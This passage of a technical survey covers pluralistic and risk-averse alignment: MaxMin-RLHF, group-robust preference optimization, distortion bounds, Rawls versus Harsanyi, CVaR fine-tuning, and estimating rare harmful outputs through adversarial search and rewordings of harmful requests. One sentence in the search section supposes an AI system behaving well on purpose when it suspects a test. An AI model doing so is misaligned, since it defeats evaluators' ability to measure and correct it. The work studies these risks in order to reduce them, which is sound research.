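EM sorted all the simulated users correctly by its fourth iteration. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Each cell shows the two groups' win rates in percent.

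| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One preference model, 1 to 1 | One preference model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| Second pair | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| Third pair | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The smaller group makes large gains of 10 to 15 points over the last column. But the paper describes an even split of users for the EM step and gives no other ratio for MaxMin-RLHF, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points. The first group also gains slightly, which suggests that these preferences were not fully opposed either.

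Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF with smaller minorities. In their version of the movie task, everyone liked short reviews, and the minority also wanted positive ones. The minority's average score fell from 0.673 when it made up 20% of the data to 0.590 when it made up 1%. A max-min policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808. The drop is probably because each group's preference model is trained only on that group's comparisons, so the max-min target relies on a poor estimate of a small minority's preferences.

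To address this, Mukherjee and colleagues learn one set of features from everyone's comparisons and only a few weights for each group. This raised the minority's score to 0.725 when its share was 20% and to 0.687 when its share was 1%. On grade-school math problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted elaborate ones, sharing features helped when the minority's share was 1% to 10% but hurt at 15% and 20%. They also state a bound in which every group's error shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. That can't be right for the weights specific to one group, because a group that had labeled nothing would get the same guarantee.

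### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues' Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO) applies the worst-group target directly to DPO, without separate preference models. The abbreviation GRPO more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm in which a "group" is several responses to one prompt.

The group-robust target is

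$$\min_\pi\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$ and each prompt names the group. Because the loss depends only on score differences, a group's zero point doesn't matter here.

Training gives each group a weight $\alpha_g$ and draws one comparison at a time. If the comparison comes from group $g$ and has loss $\ell$, the weight changes to

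$$\alpha_g \;\leftarrow\; \alpha_g\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),$$

after which the algorithm rescales all weights to sum to one. Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from group $g$. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for the fact that small groups come up less often. The policy's gradient step is then multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.4 and 0.7. With $\eta = 0.01$, the second group typically has 57% of the weight after 100 steps and 95% after 1,000. In real training, the weights also change the losses, so the first group regains influence if its loss becomes larger than the second's. For convex, bounded losses, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the averaged policy approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number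 of steps.

Their main experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They trained Gemma-2B on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. Over five runs, the group-robust version of IPO had lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between groups than standard IPO.

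The weights moved toward the second and fifth groups, on which the model did worst before preference training. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data and China the least, so a shortage of data can't fully explain why the model did worst on these groups. The experiment also ignores minorities within each country, since it counts an answer as Egypt's preference whether 51% or 95% of Egyptians chose it.

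For groups of people, Ramesh and colleagues' mixed target is

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g \;+\; \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_g,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the loss on group $g$ and the weights $\mu_g$ sum to one. It amounts to guaranteeing every group a weight of $(1-\chi)\mu_g$ and letting the worst group claim the remaining $\chi$.

Raising $\chi$ moved the solution gradually in the earlier one-parameter example, but with the essay critiques the solution jumps. If $\mu_g$ is each group's share of users, the mixed target gives the blunt answer every time when $\chi$ is below 0.375 and splits evenly when $\chi$ is above it. If both groups get $\mu_g = 0.5$, any positive $\chi$ leads to the even split. The choice of $\mu_g$ can therefore matter more than the choice of $\chi$. Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of $\chi$ to future work.

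*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives more weight to groups that have been less satisfied so far. A group whose past satisfaction is 0.7 gets about seven times the weight of a group at 0.9, but no group's weight falls to zero. In tests on survey questions with three small language models, this improved the worst group's results by up to 28% over a plain average across groups. Overall results were better than with the minimum across groups in most configurations. However, the groups' preferences came from a model that predicts survey answers, so any errors in its predictions were treated as preferences.

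### Comparisons hide how much people care

In the essay example, both groups care equally about getting the answer they prefer. If the blunt answer were only 0.1 better for the majority and the gentle answer were 1 better for the minority, the gentle answer would win even on the average target, by 0.2 to 0.08. Ordinary preference training doesn't reliably capture such differences in how much people care.

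Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, over populations of users, between the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy that the method produces. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each user chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies utility differences by $b$, so a larger $b$ means more consistent choices.

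If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

however many users there are. At $b = 5$ this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose that 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority picks the special response 99% of the time, but the majority rejects it only 62% of the time, because little is at stake for them. Overall, the special response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other response. The data looks like coin flips, although the special response has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08.

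Even the average target is therefore hard to reach from comparisons. When pooled training neglects a minority with strong preferences, it may also fail to maximize average utility. Measuring the strength of people's preferences more accurately could help without any worst-case rule.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Without a KL constraint, standard preference training has a distortion of at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 at $b = 5$. With a constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially with $b$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most of the users' comparisons are between one of two responses and a third that the reference policy almost never gives. The preference model fits those comparisons at the expense of the direct comparison between the first two, the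 only responses the policy can realistically choose.

This is a coverage problem, and later work suggests it is avoidable. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney et al., 2026) analyzes standard training with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores before the policy trains on them. According to the summary of this analysis in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), distortion grows only in proportion to $b$ if both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy.

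Low distortion for the whole population doesn't show how well each group is served, though. With equal stakes, Nash learning always gives the blunt critique, and its distortion in that example is 1, the best possible value.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

MaxMin-RLHF takes its objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximize the lowest utility of any individual. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for such a rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it. He argues that they would choose to make the worst position as good as possible, because they would have no reliable probabilities of ending up in each position and some positions would be intolerable.

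The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to argue the opposite, that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should maximize expected utility, which is the average utility over all people. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, he pointed out that maximin would forbid someone from flying to another city for a much better job, since the plane might crash. By this reasoning, a user who doesn't yet know their taste in essay critiques should choose the average rule, which offers an 80% chance of a suitable answer instead of 50%.

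How well the average rule treats the worst-off user depends on whether the same people lose every time. If the 20% who lose are different people on each prompt, the rule satisfies every user about 80% of the time, and the worst-off user does better than under a maximin rule applied to each prompt. If the same 20% always lose, the average rule never satisfies them. MaxMin-RLHF handles both cases sensibly in principle, because it averages each group's scores over prompts before taking the minimum across groups.

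Harsanyi's rule can also favor badly served users if satisfaction has diminishing returns. If a user's utility is the square root of the share of suitable answers, then under the average target the model gives the blunt critique 94% of the time instead of always, which is still far from an even split.

In 1974 Rawls wrote that maximin applies to the basic institutions of a society and not to small-scale choices, such as how a doctor should treat patients. His principle also concerns goods like income and opportunity, not satisfaction with particular outcomes. The principle therefore supports a worst-group target much more strongly for a system that controls access to jobs or public services than for one that comments on essays.

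*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues instead on procedural grounds that the learning objective itself should not systematically disadvantage any group, and that a single averaged objective does. This argument supports modeling groups separately but doesn't determine how to combine the groups. The paper's evidence comes from controlled data with fixed groups.

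Some methods fall between the average-case and worst-case targets. Brodkey and colleagues describe one that gives groups influence in proportion to their size and another that maximizes the population's welfare subject to a minimum for protected groups. With a minimum of 0.2 for the minority, both select the second row of the first table.

### Overlapping, hard-to-fit and harmful groups

Real groups overlap. A user may be a young parent who works as a nurse, and young people, parents and nurses may want different answers. Training a separate policy for every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no traits allow 1,024 combinations.

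Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by keeping one distribution over responses for each named group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the distributions for all the groups they belong to, and each comparison updates all of those distributions. For every group, the policy's distortion relative to the group's best fixed distribution is guaranteed to approach the limit that Gölz and colleagues derived. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the KL constraint allows, distortion approaches 1. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but the guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users requires about 20 times as many users in the training data as the guarantee for a group that makes up 20%.

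The first test of the new method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups and one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst group was 1.08 with the new method, 1.12 with a coffee served at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning, which learns from the whole population, was therefore worse for the worst group than a random choice. In the second test, a language model played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Random choice did worst this time, at 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the new method. In both tests, the policy chose from a handful of fixed responses and was given each user's groups.

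Comparing each group with its own best result also addresses a weakness of Group Robust Preference Optimization. As Brodkey and colleagues note, that method controls the largest loss, not how far each group is from its lowest achievable loss. A group with divided opinions can therefore hold most of the weight even when the model could improve much more for another group. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would fix this, but that loss must be estimated, and the estimate is least reliable for small groups. The group with the worst measured result may also rank last partly by chance.

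MaxMin-RLHF may have a similar problem, in that it could favor indifferent groups over neglected ones. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the group with the lowest reward always has the highest-entropy ideal policy, meaning the least decided preferences. This can't be true in general, because the arbitrary offset affects which group has the lowest reward but not any group's ideal policy.

Some groups have preferences that no developer should satisfy. Suppose 99% of people want the policy to refuse a request for help with a weapon and 1% want working instructions. If EM groups people by such choices, a policy trained with maximin provides the instructions half the time, whereas one trained on the average target never does. Maximin is more exposed to this problem because it protects every group equally, regardless of size.

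Rawls and Harsanyi largely agree that the remedy is to exclude some preferences before combining the rest. Rawls gives no weight to interests that require injustice, and Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy or malice even when computing an average. A developer can remove prohibited responses from the policy's options first and then apply maximin to the rest. A small $\chi$ gives further protection. With groups weighted by size, the mixed target keeps the answer of a 99% majority until $\chi$ reaches about 0.49. Neither measure determines which preferences to exclude, and a wrong exclusion could silence the kind of minority that a worst-group target should protect.

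## Training on the worst fraction of outputs

A worst-group target protects only groups that a developer can identify, whereas conditional value at risk (CVaR) doesn't require groups. In policy training, CVaR is the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of responses.

### Between the average and the minimum

Suppose 97% of a policy's responses score 1, 2% score 0 and 1% score −9. The average score is 0.88. CVaR is −0.2 at $\alpha = 10\%$, −4.5 at 2% and −9 at 1%. CVaR adds information here because the scores differ in size, whereas for models A and B it only repeated the average because every mistake counted the same.

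Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train on CVaR with a variational formula that goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $Z$ is the score of a random response, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The best $\eta$ is the cutoff below which the worst fraction lies. At $\alpha = 10\%$ in the example, $\eta = 1$ gives $1 - 10\,(0.01 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 1) = -0.2$, while $\eta = 0$ gives a lower value, $-0.9$. For a fixed $\eta$, the expression is an ordinary average, so training can estimate it from samples and adjust the cutoff and the policy together.

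The dual form gives the same number as a worst-case reweighting:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}[wZ] \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\; \mathbb{E}[w] = 1.$$

CVaR is a form of DRO in which no response may count more than $1/\alpha$ times. This cap prevents a single case from taking all the extra weight, which can happen under total variation. At $\alpha = 10\%$, every response that scores −9 or 0 counts ten times, and the rest of the weight goes to responses that score 1. At $\alpha = 1$, every response must count exactly once, which gives the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the cap disappears and CVaR approaches the lowest score the policy ever produces.

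### Worst prompts and worst responses

The "worst 10%" can mean prompts, responses to one prompt, or responses pooled across all prompts. Suppose a failure scores 0 and a success scores 1. One policy always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the others, while a second fails 10% of the time on every prompt.

| Measure | Always fails on 10% of prompts | Fails 10% of the time on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
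| Average score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Worst 10% of prompts, by average score | 0 | 0.9 |
| Worst 10% of responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.9 | 0 |
| Worst 10% of all responses, pooled | 0 | 0 |

The second row would make a developer fix the first policy, and the third row would make a developer fix the second.

Existing methods differ in what they take the worst fraction of. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) draw a batch of prompts with one response each and train on the responses with the lowest returns, so they pool prompts and responses. Liu and colleagues take the lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and average over prompts. They describe Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues' method as doing the same, although its algorithm pools the batch. Chen and colleagues take the worst fraction of prompts.

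### Where the KL penalty goes

Liu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from each response's score before they look for the tail. The quantity in their target is

$$G(x,y) = r(x,y) - s_\pi(x,y),$$

where $s_\pi(x,y)$ is the implicit score from DPO, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy.

The paper doesn't mention that this choice makes $\pi_r$, the exact solution of the ordinary objective, the best policy at every $\alpha$ if the policy can treat every prompt separately. Under $\pi_r$, $G$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response to a prompt, so its tail average equals its average. No policy has a higher average of $G$, and a tail average can never exceed the average. Any differences between levels of $\alpha$ must therefore come from models or training runs that fall short of the exact optimum.

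The result is different if one takes CVaR of the score alone and subtracts the KL divergence afterwards. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\eta - r(x,y))_+}{\alpha\beta}\Big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, this target divides the odds of a response one point below the cutoff by 22,000, compared with 2.7 in ordinary training. Responses above the cutoff keep their original odds relative to each other, however high they score. The target would therefore leave the earlier overrated set at one in a million, whereas ordinary training with $\beta = 0.2$ raised it to 2.2%. However, it does not reward the policy for turning an adequate response into an excellent one.

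### The cost of sampling the tail

At $\alpha = 0.01$, training uses about one output in a hundred, although the policy has to generate all of them and the preference model has to score them. Liu and colleagues draw 32 responses to each prompt, so 72% of prompts would have no sampled response from their worst 1%.

The few responses that remain also get large weights, which makes the gradient noisy. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on its mean squared error that grows like $1/\alpha^2$, so going from $\alpha = 0.1$ to 0.01 makes the bound 100 times larger. The bound is pessimistic once the cutoff is roughly right, because a share $\alpha$ of responses then has weight $1/\alpha$ and the variance grows only about tenfold. Even so, nobody has tested these methods with $\alpha$ as low as 0.01. The lowest value Liu and colleagues used was 0.1, and Chaudhary and colleagues used 0.4 and 0.2 in their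 main experiments.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Training only on failures from the start would give a policy few good responses to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model fine-tuned on positive examples, train on whole batches for the first 30 iterations, and then drop a steadily growing share of the highest-scoring responses. In their movie-review task, the share of responses kept fell to 40% only for the last ten of 194 iterations.

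The policies had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, or continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers supplied the scores. The table shows average scores on the prompts that scored lowest before the policy continued them. The GPT-2 figures include standard deviations over three runs, and the GPT-J figures come from one run.

| Task and model | Standard training | Risk-averse training |
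|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

These are averages over hard prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst continuations were or how often they occurred. A policy could improve these averages and still write a vile continuation once in a thousand attempts.

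In single runs, average reward over all prompts rose from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on movie reviews and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on web text. But the policies became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 22.1 to 23.0 and from 147 to 155, respectively. The risk-averse policies may have gained some of their higher scores by drifting further from the reference policy.

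### One policy for many levels of risk

Chaudhary and colleagues have to train a new policy for each $\alpha$, whereas Liu and colleagues give $\alpha$ to the policy as an input. A small network uses $\alpha$ to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's attention weights, and a second network predicts the cutoff $\eta$ for each prompt. They trained at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between, with 64 responses per prompt.

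They compared this policy with versions of the earlier method trained at one fixed level. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on movie reviews and on a set of potentially harmful requests called Safe-RLHF. Higher values are better.

| Training level | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Harmful requests, worst 20% | Harmful requests, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
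| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.84 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The size of the trade-off on reviews is unknown. Training on a narrow tail seems to improve the worst responses and lower the broader measure by 0.10, but the figures for $\alpha = 0.9$ can't all be right. Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.69 for the worst 60% of responses, which is the lowest 39 of 64. For the lowest 52 to average the reported 0.89, the 13 additional responses would have to average 1.49, which is impossible because the score is a probability. Standard deviations over five runs were also about 0.25, which is larger than the 0.10 difference.

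On harmful requests, the policy trained at 0.1 did better than the one trained at 0.9 even on the worst 80%, so there was no trade-off between these levels. The same happened on a toxicity task. Since the 0.9 target and the worst-80% measure are both close to the average, the 0.9 policy probably did worse because training had not finished or because the method learned poorly at that level.

The adjustable policy roughly matched separate policies trained for each test level, on these tasks and with models of up to 8 billion parameters. This saves training and storage, but developers still have to choose $\alpha$, and Liu and colleagues know of no accepted procedure for doing so. They also warn that someone could raise $\alpha$ to make a model less cautious. In one of their examples, the policy firmly refused a request for poison when $\alpha$ was 0.2. When $\alpha$ was 0.8, it called the request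 illegal but added that anyone attempting it should have a licensed professional supervise.

### Sampling bad responses on purpose

The sampling problem gets worse as training succeeds, because a better policy produces fewer bad responses to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a second language model that learns to write the responses the policy should avoid. Its target is

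$$\sigma(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa\, r(x,y)},$$

where $\kappa > 0$ sets how strongly low scores attract it. This is the policy tilted toward bad responses. With $\kappa = 1$, a response that scores 10 points lower than another becomes 22,000 times as likely relative to it. The factor $\pi(y \mid x)$ keeps the search on failures that the policy might actually produce.

The second model, $q$, only approximates this target, so Zhao and colleagues weight each of its samples by $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa r(x,y)}/q(y\mid x)$ and rescale the weights to sum to one. Each training step combines ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses with a term that lowers the policy's probability of producing the bad responses sampled from $q$. They train $q$ with a loss that penalizes it for missing any kind of response that is likely under the target, because a failure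 that $q$ never generates gets no direct correction.

In a small test, Zhao and colleagues had DistilGPT2 continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability that a continuation contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, while the new method kept reducing it to a much lower level. Average reward was nearly identical. This test is better than most because the word list defines failure independently of the learned score.

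The larger tests used two small chat models, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. A response counted as bad if its preference score fell below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. On held-out prompts, the new method generally gave a better combination of KL-penalized average score and frequency of bad responses. It used half as many policy updates as the alternatives, since half of its samples came from $q$. It also seemed to resist automated attacks better, though that test had only ten prompts.

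This advantage depends on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, the policies took longer to converge, and the new method fell far behind alternatives that had made twice as many updates. If the model rarely fails initially, $q$ may also have too few failures to learn from.

### When the score misses the tail

All three training methods use a learned score to identify the worst responses, so they can directly correct a failure only if the scoring model rates it poorly.

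Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are harmful, with a true value of −9, and all others have a value of 1. The preference model detects four fifths of the harmful responses and scores the rest as ordinary. If training removes all the harmful responses the model detects, 0.2% of responses are still harmful. CVaR at 1% is then 1 by the learned scores, but its true value is $0.2 \times (-9) + 0.8 \times 1 = -1$. This is a large improvement on the true value of −9 before training, but the learned scores don't reflect the remaining harm.

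The problem is worse if the preference model gives the highest scores to harmful responses, as model B may do with instructions for a weapon. Refusals may then be in the tail, and lowering $\alpha$ doesn't bring the harmful responses any closer to it. Training against the tail could even make harmful responses more common, because any probability taken from refusals has to go to other responses.

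Zhao and colleagues set their thresholds low because higher ones would have included many responses that were merely irrelevant or nonsensical. They acknowledge that the low thresholds miss some undesirable responses. Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge their policies, and it mostly agreed with their ranking of the methods. A second judge can catch errors that only the first makes, but only human ratings can reveal errors that both make.

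### Calibrating the cutoff with human ratings

Chen and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and use human ratings to choose a cutoff on a machine score. Their example is toxicity, where a higher score is worse. For each of $n$ prompts, the policy generates a set of candidate responses, each scored by the machine and rated by people. For any cutoff $\lambda$, the system may use only candidates with a machine score below $\lambda$. Each prompt's loss is the worst human rating among those candidates, or 0 if none remain and the system declines to answer. Raising the cutoff can only add candidates, so it never lowers this loss.

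Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of prompts, and $\tau$ the highest tail average that the developer will accept. The calibration step picks

$$\hat\lambda = \max\Big\{\lambda:\; \hat R(\lambda') + z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\lambda')}{\sqrt{n}} \le \tau \;\text{ for all } \lambda' \le \lambda\Big\}.$$

The second term is a safety margin for sampling error. Here $\hat\sigma$ estimates the spread, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.64 for 95% confidence. The result is the most permissive cutoff at which the tail average, including this margin, stays within the limit.

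The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration prompts, the true tail average of human ratings is at most $\tau$, whichever permitted candidate the system shows. For the main version of the method, this guarantee holds only in the limit of many prompts. For two variants, it holds for any number of prompts, but they set stricter cutoffs than necessary.

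The machine score can be arbitrarily bad without breaking the guarantee. A bad score only means that more drafts fail the cutoff, so the system has to generate more of them. If one draft in five passes, it needs five on average. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing drafts until one passes, but this can go beyond what they calibrated. They counted a refusal when none of a prompt's original candidates passed, but a later draft that passes could be toxic.

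The guarantee depends on an assumption about the prompts. Conformal methods like this one usually assume exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration prompts with future prompts would not change the probability of the data. Chen and colleagues make the stronger assumption that all prompts are drawn independently from one distribution. Suppose the permitted responses have a toxicity of 0.8 on dangerous prompts and 0.1 on all others. If 2% of prompts are dangerous, the average over the worst 10% is 0.24, just within a limit of 0.25. If their share rises to 20%, the worst 10% consists entirely of responses to dangerous prompts, and the average becomes 0.8.

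In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 7B answered 10,000 prompts, 60% of which were used for calibration. The original version of Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, stood in for human raters, and a copy that the researchers had retrained on a biased sample supplied the machine scores. The "human" ratings had a heavier tail than the machine scores, so a developer who relied on the machine scores would have underestimated how toxic the worst responses were. This result illustrates what a mismatch can look like but isn't evidence of how real raters differ from classifiers. All versions of the method kept the tail average on the remaining prompts within the limit, and they used fewer resources when the two classifiers agreed more closely.

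Calibration at this scale with real people could take up to 192,000 ratings (6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidates each). Even then, the tail average at $\alpha = 0.1\%$ would be computed from six prompts.

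## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A sample of 6,000 prompts will usually contain no example of a failure that occurs once in a million responses. A test without failures still limits how common they can be. If each response fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ responses contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. That probability is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

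If $n$ tests produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. After ten thousand tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 300 failures per million uses. The earlier example of a billion requests required a rate of one in a hundred billion. Confirming that rate would take 300 billion tests without a failure.

The rule assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts and that the tester recognizes every failure. Suppose the tester is a preference model that flags every response scoring below a cutoff. If it flags four fifths of the true failures, the upper bound after ten thousand tests without a flag is 375 failures per million. If it never flags some kind of failure, the test puts no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

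Testing each prompt only once also misses failures that depend on chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, a language-model grader flagged at least one as harmful for 74.0% of the requests. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of the requests, but the rate can't have been that high for every model, since only 17.9% of the requests had a flagged response from Olmo-3-7B.

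Developers can try to get past the limit of random testing by searching for failures, extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a test, or calculating the failure probability from the model's internals.

### Searching for a bad input

Adversarial search looks for inputs that make a system fail, for instance by repeatedly altering the most promising ones. One confirmed example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it will occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice.

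The worst response a search finds is a lower bound on how bad responses can get. If the search finds nothing, that bound is nearly worthless, because the search may have covered the wrong kind of input or stopped where small changes no longer made the response worse. Wu and Hilton (2024) add in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that training on the failures from one search method generally gives little protection against another. The Alignment Research Center warns that users may search harder than the developer did. An AI system might also behave well on purpose when it suspects a test.

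If a preference model labels the failures, the search will also find acceptable responses that the model scores too low, because any response with a low enough score counts as a failure. People can read these false alarms and discard them. But the search misses failures that the model scores highly, so reviewing its results won't reveal them.

Importance sampling turns a search into an estimate of a probability. It samples responses from a distribution $q$ that produces failures more often than the policy $\pi$ does, then corrects for the difference:

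$$\Pr_{y\sim\pi}[\,y \text{ fails}\,] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ fails}\,]\right].$$

Suppose the policy fails once in 10,000 responses, and $q$ makes every failing response 5,000 times as likely. About 250 of 500 responses from $q$ will fail. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, which gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 responses from the policy itself, the chance of seeing no failures would be 95%.

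Angell and colleagues used less safe versions of the tested models as $q$. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no failure. It also can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, and some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. Importance sampling is right on average, but if $q$ seldom produces some kind of failure that the policy does produce, most estimates will be too low. It also doesn't correct wrong labels.

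An estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword the requests without trying to get around the tested models' safeguards. For one request, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%.

### Projecting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment from the riskiest ones in a small test. They start with each query's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query with a probability of 1% will usually pass a single test, but it is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion. They convert this probability into a score,

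$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i),$$

which rises with $p_i$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the share $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ often follows a simple rule when $\psi$ is high:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the highest of $n$ queries. In terms of the elicitation probability $Q(n)$ at that score, the forecast is a power law:

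$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, $-\log Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in queries lowers it by a third of its current value, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

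In their main test, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method. Their method did better when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten.

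These results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other way to give the same instructions. A smaller test counted any response that contained a revealing keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were also larger, and a typical forecast still missed by 17 percentage points.

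The fitted line can also be used to estimate the probability that at least one response in the whole deployment fails, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This probability can be high even if no single query is very risky. Estimates made from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

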